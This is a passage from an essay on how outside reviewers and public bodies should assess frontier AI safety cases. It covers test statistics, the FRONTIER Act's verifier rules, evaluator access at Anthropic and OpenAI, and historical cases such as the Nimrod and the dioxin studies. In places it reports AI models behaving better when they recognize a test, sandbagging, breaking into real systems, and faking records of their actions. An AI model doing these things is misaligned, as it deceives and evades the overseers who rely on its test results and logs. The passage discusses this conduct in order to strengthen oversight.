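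If the reviewers count only those 3,000 runs, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Even that bound may be too low, since the model could suspect a test without writing it down.

AI models often detect that they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models recognized some tests and changed their behavior. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it admits that its methods for measuring whether models recognize tests are imperfect.

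Test awareness mainly makes good test results weaker evidence of safety, but it can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack systems that it would leave alone in ordinary work. The incidents still show that the models were capable of breaking into real systems.

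The hypothetical developer could make its copied networks more realistic, for example by replaying tasks from real customers. It could also change the argument by removing any technical means for the model's accounts to reach outside computers. The safety case would then depend much less on what the model believed about its surroundings.

### Repeating tests and recording doubts

Reviewers can seldom repeat every test, so they should repeat the most important ones, preferably with their own networks and their own way of counting failures. In 3,000 runs that the model doesn't recognize as tests, they have a 78% chance of seeing at least one break-in if the model's break-in rate is five times the limit, but only a 45% chance if it is twice the limit. A repeat of this size can expose a badly wrong result, but it can't confirm that the model meets the limit.

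Asking for the original records can be just as useful. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-in cases. While assembling transcripts at the request of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained the fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

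Reviewers should state in the final report what they couldn't check and where they disagreed with the developer or with each other. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found several subclaims weak and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a body deciding before release doesn't have.

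In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk from models that automate AI research. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A deciding body told only that METR agreed would not learn that the safety case itself was inadequate.

In the invented application, four of the five reviewers might accept the model once the developer has fixed the logs and the file dates. The fifth might still believe that the model can tell when it is being tested. The report should give the fifth reviewer's reasons and the evidence that would change their mind, such as results from a few closely monitored real tasks.

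### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The hypothetical developer, which earns $10 million a year from its model, would be exempt unless the rest of its business brought it up to both thresholds.

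To be licensed as a verifier, an organization would submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for prescribing corrections. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find it independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had passed turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing, though some may protect themselves by recommending every correction they can think of.

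The developer would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any important limits on access in its report. The verifier would report at least every six months, and each report would start a 30-day exchange.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
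| By 14 | The developer tells the verifier what corrections it has made or plans to make |
| 7 days after the reply | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate |
| By 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

Because the Under Secretary receives the report on the first day, the developer can't quietly negotiate changes to the submitted version. If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order.

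Because verifiers can't delay a release, a model could go on sale the day after one report, and the next report wouldn't be due for six months. If the hypothetical model broke into computers at five times the limit, it would break into about 250 in those six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change to a model, but someone would first have to realize it was needed.

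Under the bill, a developer that withheld records could be fined up to $1 million a day, but there is no such fine for rejecting a verifier's recommendations. Later regulations would determine when corrective action is mandatory. The model could therefore stay in use even if the verifier concluded on day 21 that the corrections were inadequate.

The annual audits that Illinois will require under SB 315 could miss both defeaters in the invented application if auditors check only whether developers follow their own frameworks.

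### Who pays the reviewer

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The bill forbids developers from tying their compliance auditors' pay to the audit's result. It has no equivalent ban for verifiers, although the Commerce Department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them. Even with a fixed fee, verifiers would be tempted to be lenient, because so few companies are large enough to need a verifier that losing one client could be very costly.

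An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how serious this problem can be. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in which plants chose and paid their auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. For another group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

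Commerce could do the same with AI verifiers by collecting fees from developers, assigning the verifiers itself and repeating some of their tests. It would need its own specialists to repeat the tests.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused it. If the invented model caused $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the owners of the computers couldn't sue the verifier, even if it had lied in its report.

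There is a reasonable argument for giving verifiers some immunity from lawsuits. A single judgment could bankrupt a small testing organization, and without immunity the best ones might refuse the work or fail every developer as a precaution. But this argument doesn't justify protecting a verifier that lies. The main deterrent to lying would then be the loss of its license, which depends on the government discovering what went wrong.

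The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were and whether there were enough of them. These reports could reveal a pattern of lenient reviews or of verifiers relying too much on one client, but they would come too late to correct a particular review.

### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Reviewers who take no fees can still depend on developers for access. METR receives no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level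 access in AI safety push* reports that other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose its examiners. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep the arrangement.

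OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

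The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI can be compared with the rights the FRONTIER Act would give a verifier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's publication terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved employees; OpenAI must be told before serious discussions with others | On request, where reasonably necessary |
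| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages | Only narrow security and confidentiality rules |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | The developer must publish the report within 30 days |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable; Apollo may explain the effect | Trade secrets, security and similar grounds; Commerce can review disputed redactions |

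In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Talking to employees matters because they can point out problems that outsiders wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

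thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's project lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so neither can follow a model through its whole period of use. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could end up with similar limits, since the Accord doesn't say how they should work.

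Evaluators' dependence on developers for access has already influenced at least one report. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

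Another problem is that when a company can stop publication, the public sees only the reviews it allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, which METR published in October under older terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal version of the report, so they had little independent evidence that the company might have wanted to keep from the public.

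Reviewers with more access may learn more that they can't publish. METR's reviewers saw extensive private data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a statement about a related study, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers have to take those conclusions partly on trust. A deciding body shouldn't have to, and could require the unredacted report before it approves a model.

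### The Nimrod and the 737 MAX

Review can fail even in industries with long experience of safety cases. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after midair refueling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and reached a very hot air duct. The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, should have identified the danger.

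The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and hadn't told the Ministry of Defence how many remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. According to the review, most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

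A good operating record is evidence of safety, and METR was right to consider it in its review of Claude Opus 4.6. But it is weak evidence about failures that need an unusual combination of events. If the first page had given the number of unresolved hazards, the ministry would have seen that most of the Nimrod work was unfinished.

Some of the people who reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA were Boeing employees. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the plane's new flight control system wrongly pushed the nose down. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) found that several of the Boeing reviewers knew about this and didn't tell the FAA.

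Boeing also made the system more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about the system to assess it independently. After a similar change to an AI system, reviewers of its safety case would need to reopen every step that relied on the old design. They would also need a way for the developer's employees to report bad results without going through their managers.

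### The critique from safety engineering

Safety engineers call a review that merely approves paperwork "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for frontier AI could end up as paper safety. They object mainly that developers build a model first and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

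They want a safety case to start with the earliest development decisions and continue until the system is retired. The developer would keep a log of hazards, record what it did about each one, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. They also criticize a published template designed to show that a model can't carry out new kinds of cyberattack, because it goes directly from a claim to test results without explaining why the results support the claim. The invented developer made the same mistake when it assumed its model would behave the same way in trials and in real work.

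Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a diagram covering two dangers, a model that hides its aims and one that helps people make weapons. They don't apply it to a real system, so there is no evidence yet that it would find more problems. The Nimrod also had a hazard log, but it did little good because nobody dealt with the open entries. Engineers can predict how a stronger pipe will affect leaks much better than AI developers can predict how a change in training will affect a model.

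Records from development would still help with the second defeater in the invented application. If the model recognizes most tests, more clean runs of the same kind add little evidence. The reviewers could instead use the records to check whether training ever rewarded the model for getting around access controls. Apollo plans a similar check at OpenAI of the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls.

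## Separating technical findings, disputed facts and value judgments

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model repairs its logs and file dates, repeats the test and again reports 30,000 clean runs. Three disagreements remain. The fifth reviewer still doubts that the runs resemble customers' real work. A former employee says the company removed 40 failed runs from the record. And some small businesses, whose computers the model might enter, think one break-in per 10,000 tasks is too many.

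If a deciding body gave all three disagreements to a panel of AI experts, the experts would have to guess whether the former employee was lying. They would also decide how much risk other people must bear, which their training doesn't qualify them to do. If the body put all three to a vote, a majority would be declaring the test networks realistic without having examined them.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it | Who should hear it |
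|---|---|---|---|
| Do the test runs resemble customers' use? | Technical finding | Comparing the test networks with real ones; more runs | Independent experts |
| Did the developer remove 40 failed runs? | Disputed fact | Original files, bills for computing time, sworn testimony | A judge or hearing officer |
| Is 1 in 10,000 acceptable? | Value judgment | A public choice, with reasons | Elected members, or officials who answer to them |

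Experts would judge whether the runs are realistic by comparing the test copies with a random sample of customers' networks. They would check features that could affect break-ins, such as stored passwords and outdated software. If they publish their method, other experts can repeat the comparison. A lawyer's questions might expose a weak assumption, but a witness's confidence isn't evidence that the copies are realistic.

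The claim about the 40 runs concerns what particular people did. A hearing officer could order the developer to hand over its files and check the run numbers for gaps. The bill for computing time might cover 30,040 runs. The bill is better evidence than the model's own logs, since some agents in OpenAI's July test faked records of their actions. The engineer in charge would testify under oath, and the other side could ask why the files disappeared the day before the review. Cross-examination is useful here because the engineer may have a reason to lie.

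This dispute could decide the application. If all 40 runs ended in break-ins, the model's measured rate is about 13 times the limit. Even one break-in would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the case would fail.

Customers get the benefits while other people bear the risk, so no hearing or test can show that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. A public authority has to decide whether that is fair. It should hear from the people at risk and explain its choice, and voters should be able to remove the officials who made it or those who appointed them.

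### Facts about the parties and facts about the world

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, proposed a similar distinction in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1942. Adjudicative facts are about the parties to a case, for example what a company did and why. Legislative facts are general facts that help an agency make law or policy.

Two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver show why the difference matters. In 1908 the Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing before the city charged each of them for paving their street. In 1915 it held that the state could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. A landowner may know something about their own land that the city doesn't, but has no such advantage on a question that affects everyone alike.

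Davis wrote in *The Requirement of Opportunity to Be Heard in the Administrative Process* that the purpose of a hearing is to make better-informed decisions and protect the people affected. Those people can supply information and arguments and test the material the agency relies on.

The alleged removal of 40 runs is an adjudicative fact. Whether AI models in general behave differently when they recognize a test is a legislative fact, and an agency could collect written evidence on it from any researcher. The realism of this developer's tests is harder to classify. It concerns one company, which should have a chance to challenge the agency's conclusions, but assessing it requires mostly expert analysis. Davis's distinction therefore helps to show who is entitled to contest a fact, while the choice between technical testing and witness testimony depends on what kind of evidence could settle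 it.

### Questions that science can't answer

Science can't answer some questions of fact, even though they can be stated in scientific terms. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called these questions "trans-scientific" in a 1972 article in the journal *Minerva*. His best-known example was whether very low doses of radiation cause mutations. Detecting a half-percent increase in the mutation rate of mice with 95% confidence would require about 8 billion mice.

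The worst AI catastrophes raise the same difficulty. As noted earlier, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to show that the annual probability of one is at most one in ten million. Experts can still say which accidents seem possible and which arguments are weak. But if they state a probability as though they had measured it, the public may mistake their guess for a finding.

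A letter to *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. A deciding body needs to know which kind it has. Better methods of examining a model's internal workings may one day show whether it recognizes when it is being tested, so it could make sense to delay a release or allow only a small one while researchers work on this. But waiting won't produce 30 million years of data, so for a question of that kind the deciding body has to rely on indirect arguments and the burden of proof.

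### Risk assessment and risk management

The US government adopted a version of this separation in regulating chemicals. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment (estimating the harm) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later described the report as groundbreaking and said it had built the report's principles into its practice.

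The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* lists four steps in a risk assessment: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. For a chemical, assessors find out whether it can cause a disease, how the risk rises with the dose and how much of it people encounter, and then combine the answers. For the invented model, they would find out whether it can break into computers, how the rate of break-ins rises as customers give it wider access, and how many tasks involve such access. They could then estimate the number of break-ins per year. Managers would use the estimate to decide whether to refuse the release, restrict the model's accounts or approve the release as it stands.

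The Red Book didn't recommend moving assessors into a separate organization, since they need to know which options the managers are considering. It also acknowledged that assessors must sometimes choose between plausible assumptions because the data run out, and it called for agencies to write guidelines for those choices in advance. Because assessors have to make such choices, their estimates may depend on more than the evidence.

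### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued 30 years earlier, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they do their work properly. He reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never proves completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

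In the invented application, 30,000 clean runs are enough at 95% confidence, but at 99% the developer would need about 46,000. Statistics can't determine which level to use. A reviewer who chooses 95% and writes that the model meets the limit has accepted a test with a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the limit. That could be reasonable for a tool that might delete a few files, but it probably isn't for one that might help to spread a virus.

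Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extends the argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argues that scientists also take this risk when they choose a method, classify their data and decide which background assumptions to adopt. In her view, if they can foresee that an error would harm people, they should take that harm into account.

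Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant, that Dow Chemical published in 1978. Researchers fed the chemical to rats for two years and examined slides of the rats' livers. Other pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 for the paper industry. Douglas gives the number of female rats in which each group found liver tumors.

| Reading of the slides | No dioxin | Middle dose | High dose |
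|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, Dow Chemical | 9 of 86 | 20 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1980, for the EPA | 16 of 86 | 27 of 50 | 33 of 47 |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 | 9 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading disagreed about how to classify what they saw and decided by majority vote. Their lower tumor counts led Maine to relax its dioxin rules. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some tumors, and the public may get too little protection, while one who calls them all tumors will count too many, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls.

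Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, because a strict or lenient pathologist would then treat all the groups alike. It couldn't work fully here because dioxin had visibly damaged the livers at the two higher doses, where most of the borderline growths also appeared.

In all three readings, rats given the middle dose had significantly more tumors than rats given no dioxin, but the difference fell from 35 percentage points in 1980 to 16 in 1990. The profession had adopted a new system for classifying rat liver growths in the meantime, so the figures don't show that the pathologists' values caused the change. Douglas's argument doesn't depend on showing that, because it is about how scientists should handle borderline cases.

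Background assumptions can matter even more. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that any dose carries some risk. The Dow study couldn't settle the question, because 50 rats per dose are too few to reveal a 1% increase in cancer. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't, such as the United States.

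### Two honest experts

The same thing could happen with the invented model. In five of the 30,000 runs that the developer counted as clean, the log shows the model opening a connection to an outside computer but ends before showing whether the model got in. Two experts study the logs and agree that each connection has a 30% chance of having been a break-in, but they still have to decide how to count the five runs.

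The first expert thinks that missing a real break-in is four times as bad as recording a false one. Let p be the probability that a run contained a break-in. Counting it as a break-in risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of 1 − p. Leaving it out risks a miss, with an expected cost of 4p. She should count it if

4p > 1 − p

which means that p is above 20%. She records five break-ins, and the case fails. The second expert thinks the two errors are equally bad, so he counts a run only if p is above 50%. He records none, and the case passes.

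Neither expert has made a scientific mistake. But a deciding body that saw only the second expert's report would read "no break-ins in 30,000 runs" and might never learn about the five connections. If the five runs are independent, the chance that at least one was a real break-in is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The second expert has hidden this strong reason to doubt the whole record by rounding each run down to zero separately.

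### Fixing the values in advance

Experts could keep values out of their work by leaving value judgments to the people who use it, a view Douglas attributes to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin. The experts would report a 30% chance for each connection, and the deciding body would weigh the consequences. Rudner had already argued that an expert who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and so has decided that the evidence for that number is strong enough.

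Rudner is right about the logic, but the remaining judgment may not matter much. If the experts had put the probability at 20% instead, the chance of at least one break-in would be 67%, and at 40% it would be 92%. Nobody could call the record clean in either case. Reporting the probability moves most of the value judgment to people with the authority to make it.

Douglas's stronger objection is that scientists make many choices the public never sees. They may choose a method or discard a doubtful measurement without reporting it, so nobody else can weigh the consequences. She also thinks scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable results of their mistakes.

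A public authority can deal with much of this by making the choices before the test. It would publish the acceptable failure probability, the confidence level, the rule for ambiguous runs and the grounds on which a developer may discard a run. If the rule counted any run with more than a 20% chance of a break-in, the two experts would both have recorded five. They could still disagree about the 30%, but further analysis of the logs can reduce that disagreement.

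Rudner would probably have welcomed this. He thought scientists could become more objective by being precise about the value judgments in their work, and that those who ignored such judgments would make them haphazardly. Douglas also prefers to discuss the values openly. She concluded in her 1998 dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, that risk assessors can't claim to be free of values and that regulators have to change their process accordingly.

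The authority won't foresee every choice. For example, nobody might have considered before the test that a log could end in the middle of a connection. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some criticisms of Rudner but concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers still have to make value judgments. A reviewer with hundreds of small doubts can't put them all in a summary. But reviewers can at least report every unforeseen choice that would change the result, give the result both ways and leave the choice to the deciding body.

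### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and head of an industrial research laboratory, made the most ambitious attempt to separate facts from values in public decisions. In 1967 he proposed an "institution for scientific judgment", which journalists later renamed the science court. Jurs explains in *Science Court* (2010) that Kantrowitz distrusted committees of scientific advisers because their members often had fixed opinions and didn't answer to the public. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, keep advocates from acting as judges, and publish the results. He added cross-examination to the proposal in 1975.

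In 1976, President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, to work out the details. Scientists on each side of a dispute would submit a list of factual claims, and any claim the other side accepted would go on the record. The two sides would then argue about the rest and question each other in front of a panel of scientists from neighboring fields. The panel would publish a report of the agreed claims, its findings on the disputed ones and the points nobody could yet settle, without recommending a policy.

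About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and some objected strongly. The physicist Barry Casper argued that even choosing the questions for the court involved political judgments. Others thought that scientists should look for the truth together instead of trying to win, that anyone competent to judge would already have an opinion, or that the court's rulings would silence scientists in the minority.

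By January 1977, the leaders of 28 scientific organizations had nevertheless endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter, who replaced Ford that month, had supported the general idea during the campaign, but his administration had other priorities, and the full trial never took place. Kantrowitz later said that politicians and scientists in Washington didn't want an institution they might be unable to control.

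#### Minnesota and the fusion reactors

Minnesota nearly held a science court over a 172-mile high-voltage power line that two electric utilities wanted to run across farmland in the west of the state. Farmers protested, and in March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed the court to consider whether the line would endanger people's health. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978), which also covers science courts, describes how the plan failed. The utilities agreed with the governor that the court should consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to examine whether the line was needed, where else it could go and whether the utilities should be able to take their land. They also wanted the governor to act as judge, so that an elected official would decide. Perpich rejected both demands, and the court never met.

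Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed protesters and concluded that the farmers objected mainly to giving up their land, without their consent, for a project they thought unnecessary, and that health was never their main concern. The farmers had emphasized health partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, gave them a way to raise it. A science court could have answered the health question perfectly without resolving their main objections.

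The predecessor of the federal Department of Energy had more success that spring using a similar procedure to compare 11 fusion reactor designs. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for flaws, and a panel scored the physics, the engineering and the usefulness of the finished reactor. James Decker, who led the committee that organized the reviews, was generally pleased, although some critics didn't take the job seriously. Other critics changed their minds when the advocates produced convincing evidence, which lawyers representing a client could hardly have done. Kantrowitz noted that the agency, unlike Perpich, had the power to impose the procedure.

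The fusion experts also had an easier task because they all shared the agency's goal of finding a good reactor. People who disagree about releasing an AI model may not share a goal. A deciding body would therefore need the power to order a technical hearing, and it would have to give opponents somewhere else to raise their other objections.

#### Mazur's smaller trials

Allan Mazur, a sociologist with degrees in physics and engineering, served on the task force and looks back on the plan in *The Science Court* (1993). He tried out the first stages of the procedure in a dispute over the health effects of power lines in New York State. The scientists on the two sides had appeared at the same official hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked two scientists who considered the lines dangerous to list their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims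 were vague and impossible to test. The two scientists revised the list, and their opponents found it much better.

Experts can be vague without being dishonest. Mazur (1981) observed that experts in a heated controversy tend to state their position in terms that are hard to refute, especially if they have few resources and are challenging an established view. A written exchange makes them commit to a definite position.

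Kantrowitz held similar hearings at universities on the leaking chemicals at Love Canal and on missile defense. Mazur concluded from all these trials that the participants had little trouble separating factual questions from policy and disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Mazur also found that existing knowledge could never resolve the remaining disagreements, usually because suitable data were missing. Judges could only have said that nobody knew, so Mazur would now leave them out and keep only a referee.

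He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into taking part. In the invented case, the developer would presumably resist a hearing while the model seemed likely to be approved and demand one after a refusal.

These trials are limited evidence, because they were small, most took place in universities, and supporters of the plan ran or reported all of them. But they suggest an answer to Douglas. Mazur concedes that all facts involve some values, but he thinks values cause no practical trouble if both sides share them or if they are too subtle to affect a decision. Trouble comes when people find different facts because they want different policies. That was a danger with the two experts in the invented application, whose counts would have led to opposite decisions.

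An adversarial exchange can make experts state their claims precisely and can reveal where they agree, but it can't supply missing data. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, compares four ways of using science in regulation and argues that a science court would be less useful than procedures designed for the kind of science regulators need.

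For the invented application, Mazur's version without judges would probably be enough. The fifth reviewer might first claim that the tests are unrealistic. The developer would object that this is too vague, and the reviewer could then claim that fewer than half of customers' networks have the same security settings as any of the test copies. Both sides might well agree to check this with a survey.

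### A sorting procedure

A deciding body can sort most disagreements with three questions.

1. Would a complete record of what happened settle the matter? If so, it is a disputed fact, for a hearing with documents and witnesses.
2. Would better tests or analysis probably bring well-informed experts to agree? If so, it is a technical finding, for independent experts.
3. Would people still disagree if they accepted all the same facts and findings? If so, it is a value judgment, for an accountable public body.

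A disagreement that gets more than one "yes" is mixed, and the deciding body should split it into its parts. Suppose the developer admits that it removed the 40 runs but says the test computers had crashed. A hearing can establish who deleted the files and whether crash reports exist. Experts can then judge whether the crashes were related to the model, for example, because it attacked the network. If they were unrelated, the other 30,000 runs still support the limit.

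If the files are gone and nobody can tell whether the missing runs were break-ins, someone has to decide what to assume. Under a rule that counts every missing run as a break-in, this model would fail, perhaps unfairly, but developers would have a strong reason to keep their records. That choice is a value judgment, and the authority should have made it before the test.

The public authority should set its limits and rules first, while nobody knows whom they will favor. The hearing on disputed facts should come next, followed by the expert analysis, because experts who work from an incomplete record will have to start again.

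Legal terms often combine an estimate with a value judgment, as "material" does in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Congress or the Commerce Department could set the minimum probability that counts as material and leave only the estimate to the experts.

Some mixed disputes, such as whether low doses of dioxin are safe, can't be cleanly separated into questions of fact and value. For these, the experts should report whether the model passes under each reasonable assumption. If it passes under all of them, or fails under all of them, the deciding body doesn't need to choose one. If the result changes, the body should choose an assumption and publish its reasons.

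People will also disagree about how to classify a question, because the classification can decide who wins. A developer that expects a hostile public might call the limit of 1 in 10,000 a technical matter, and opponents who have lost the technical argument might call the realism of the tests a question of values. Neither the experts nor the parties should have the final say on which questions are technical.

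It would be better for the deciding body to appoint a referee who has no part in judging the safety case. The referee would hear both sides briefly and give a written ruling within, say, five days. The deciding body could overrule the referee if it explained why. Anyone who still objected could raise the point in an appeal against the final decision, but couldn't stop the process in the meantime.

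When the referee is unsure, the safest course is to treat the dispute as mixed. An unnecessary referral to the public authority wastes some time, but if a value judgment goes only to experts, the public may never learn of it.

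## Deciding how much weight expert advice carries

Four of the five reviewers of the invented application now accept the model. The fifth still believes that the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them than in real work. This objection has no effect if the deciding body can approve the release without mentioning it, but requiring the fifth reviewer's agreement would let one person control the outcome.

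Between these extremes, a procedure can require the deciding body either to respond to the doubt or to disprove it. The right choice depends on the kind of dispute.

### Four levels of deference

| Level | What the deciding body must do to go against the advice | Disputes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Advice it may ignore | Nothing | Value judgments |
| Advice it must answer | Publish its reasons | Most technical findings |
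| Advice that stands unless rebutted | Produce evidence that outweighs it | Technical findings from the advisers' own tests; disputed facts after a hearing |
| Advice that binds | It can't go against it | Narrow measurements under rules that the authority fixed in advance |

Advice that the deciding body may ignore is quick and leaves no doubt about who is responsible for the decision. It suits value judgments, which experts have no special authority to make. It is risky for technical findings, because a body that wants to approve a model can drop an awkward finding and outsiders may not notice.

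A duty to answer leaves the deciding body free to disagree, but it must give a reason it is willing to publish. It might write that the model behaved the same way in 500 closely monitored tasks on real networks. The fifth reviewer could then check whether those tasks were a fair comparison. But officials can satisfy the duty with an empty sentence, such as "We considered the comment and weren't persuaded." A rule can make this harder by requiring them to address each of the reviewer's reasons and cite evidence.

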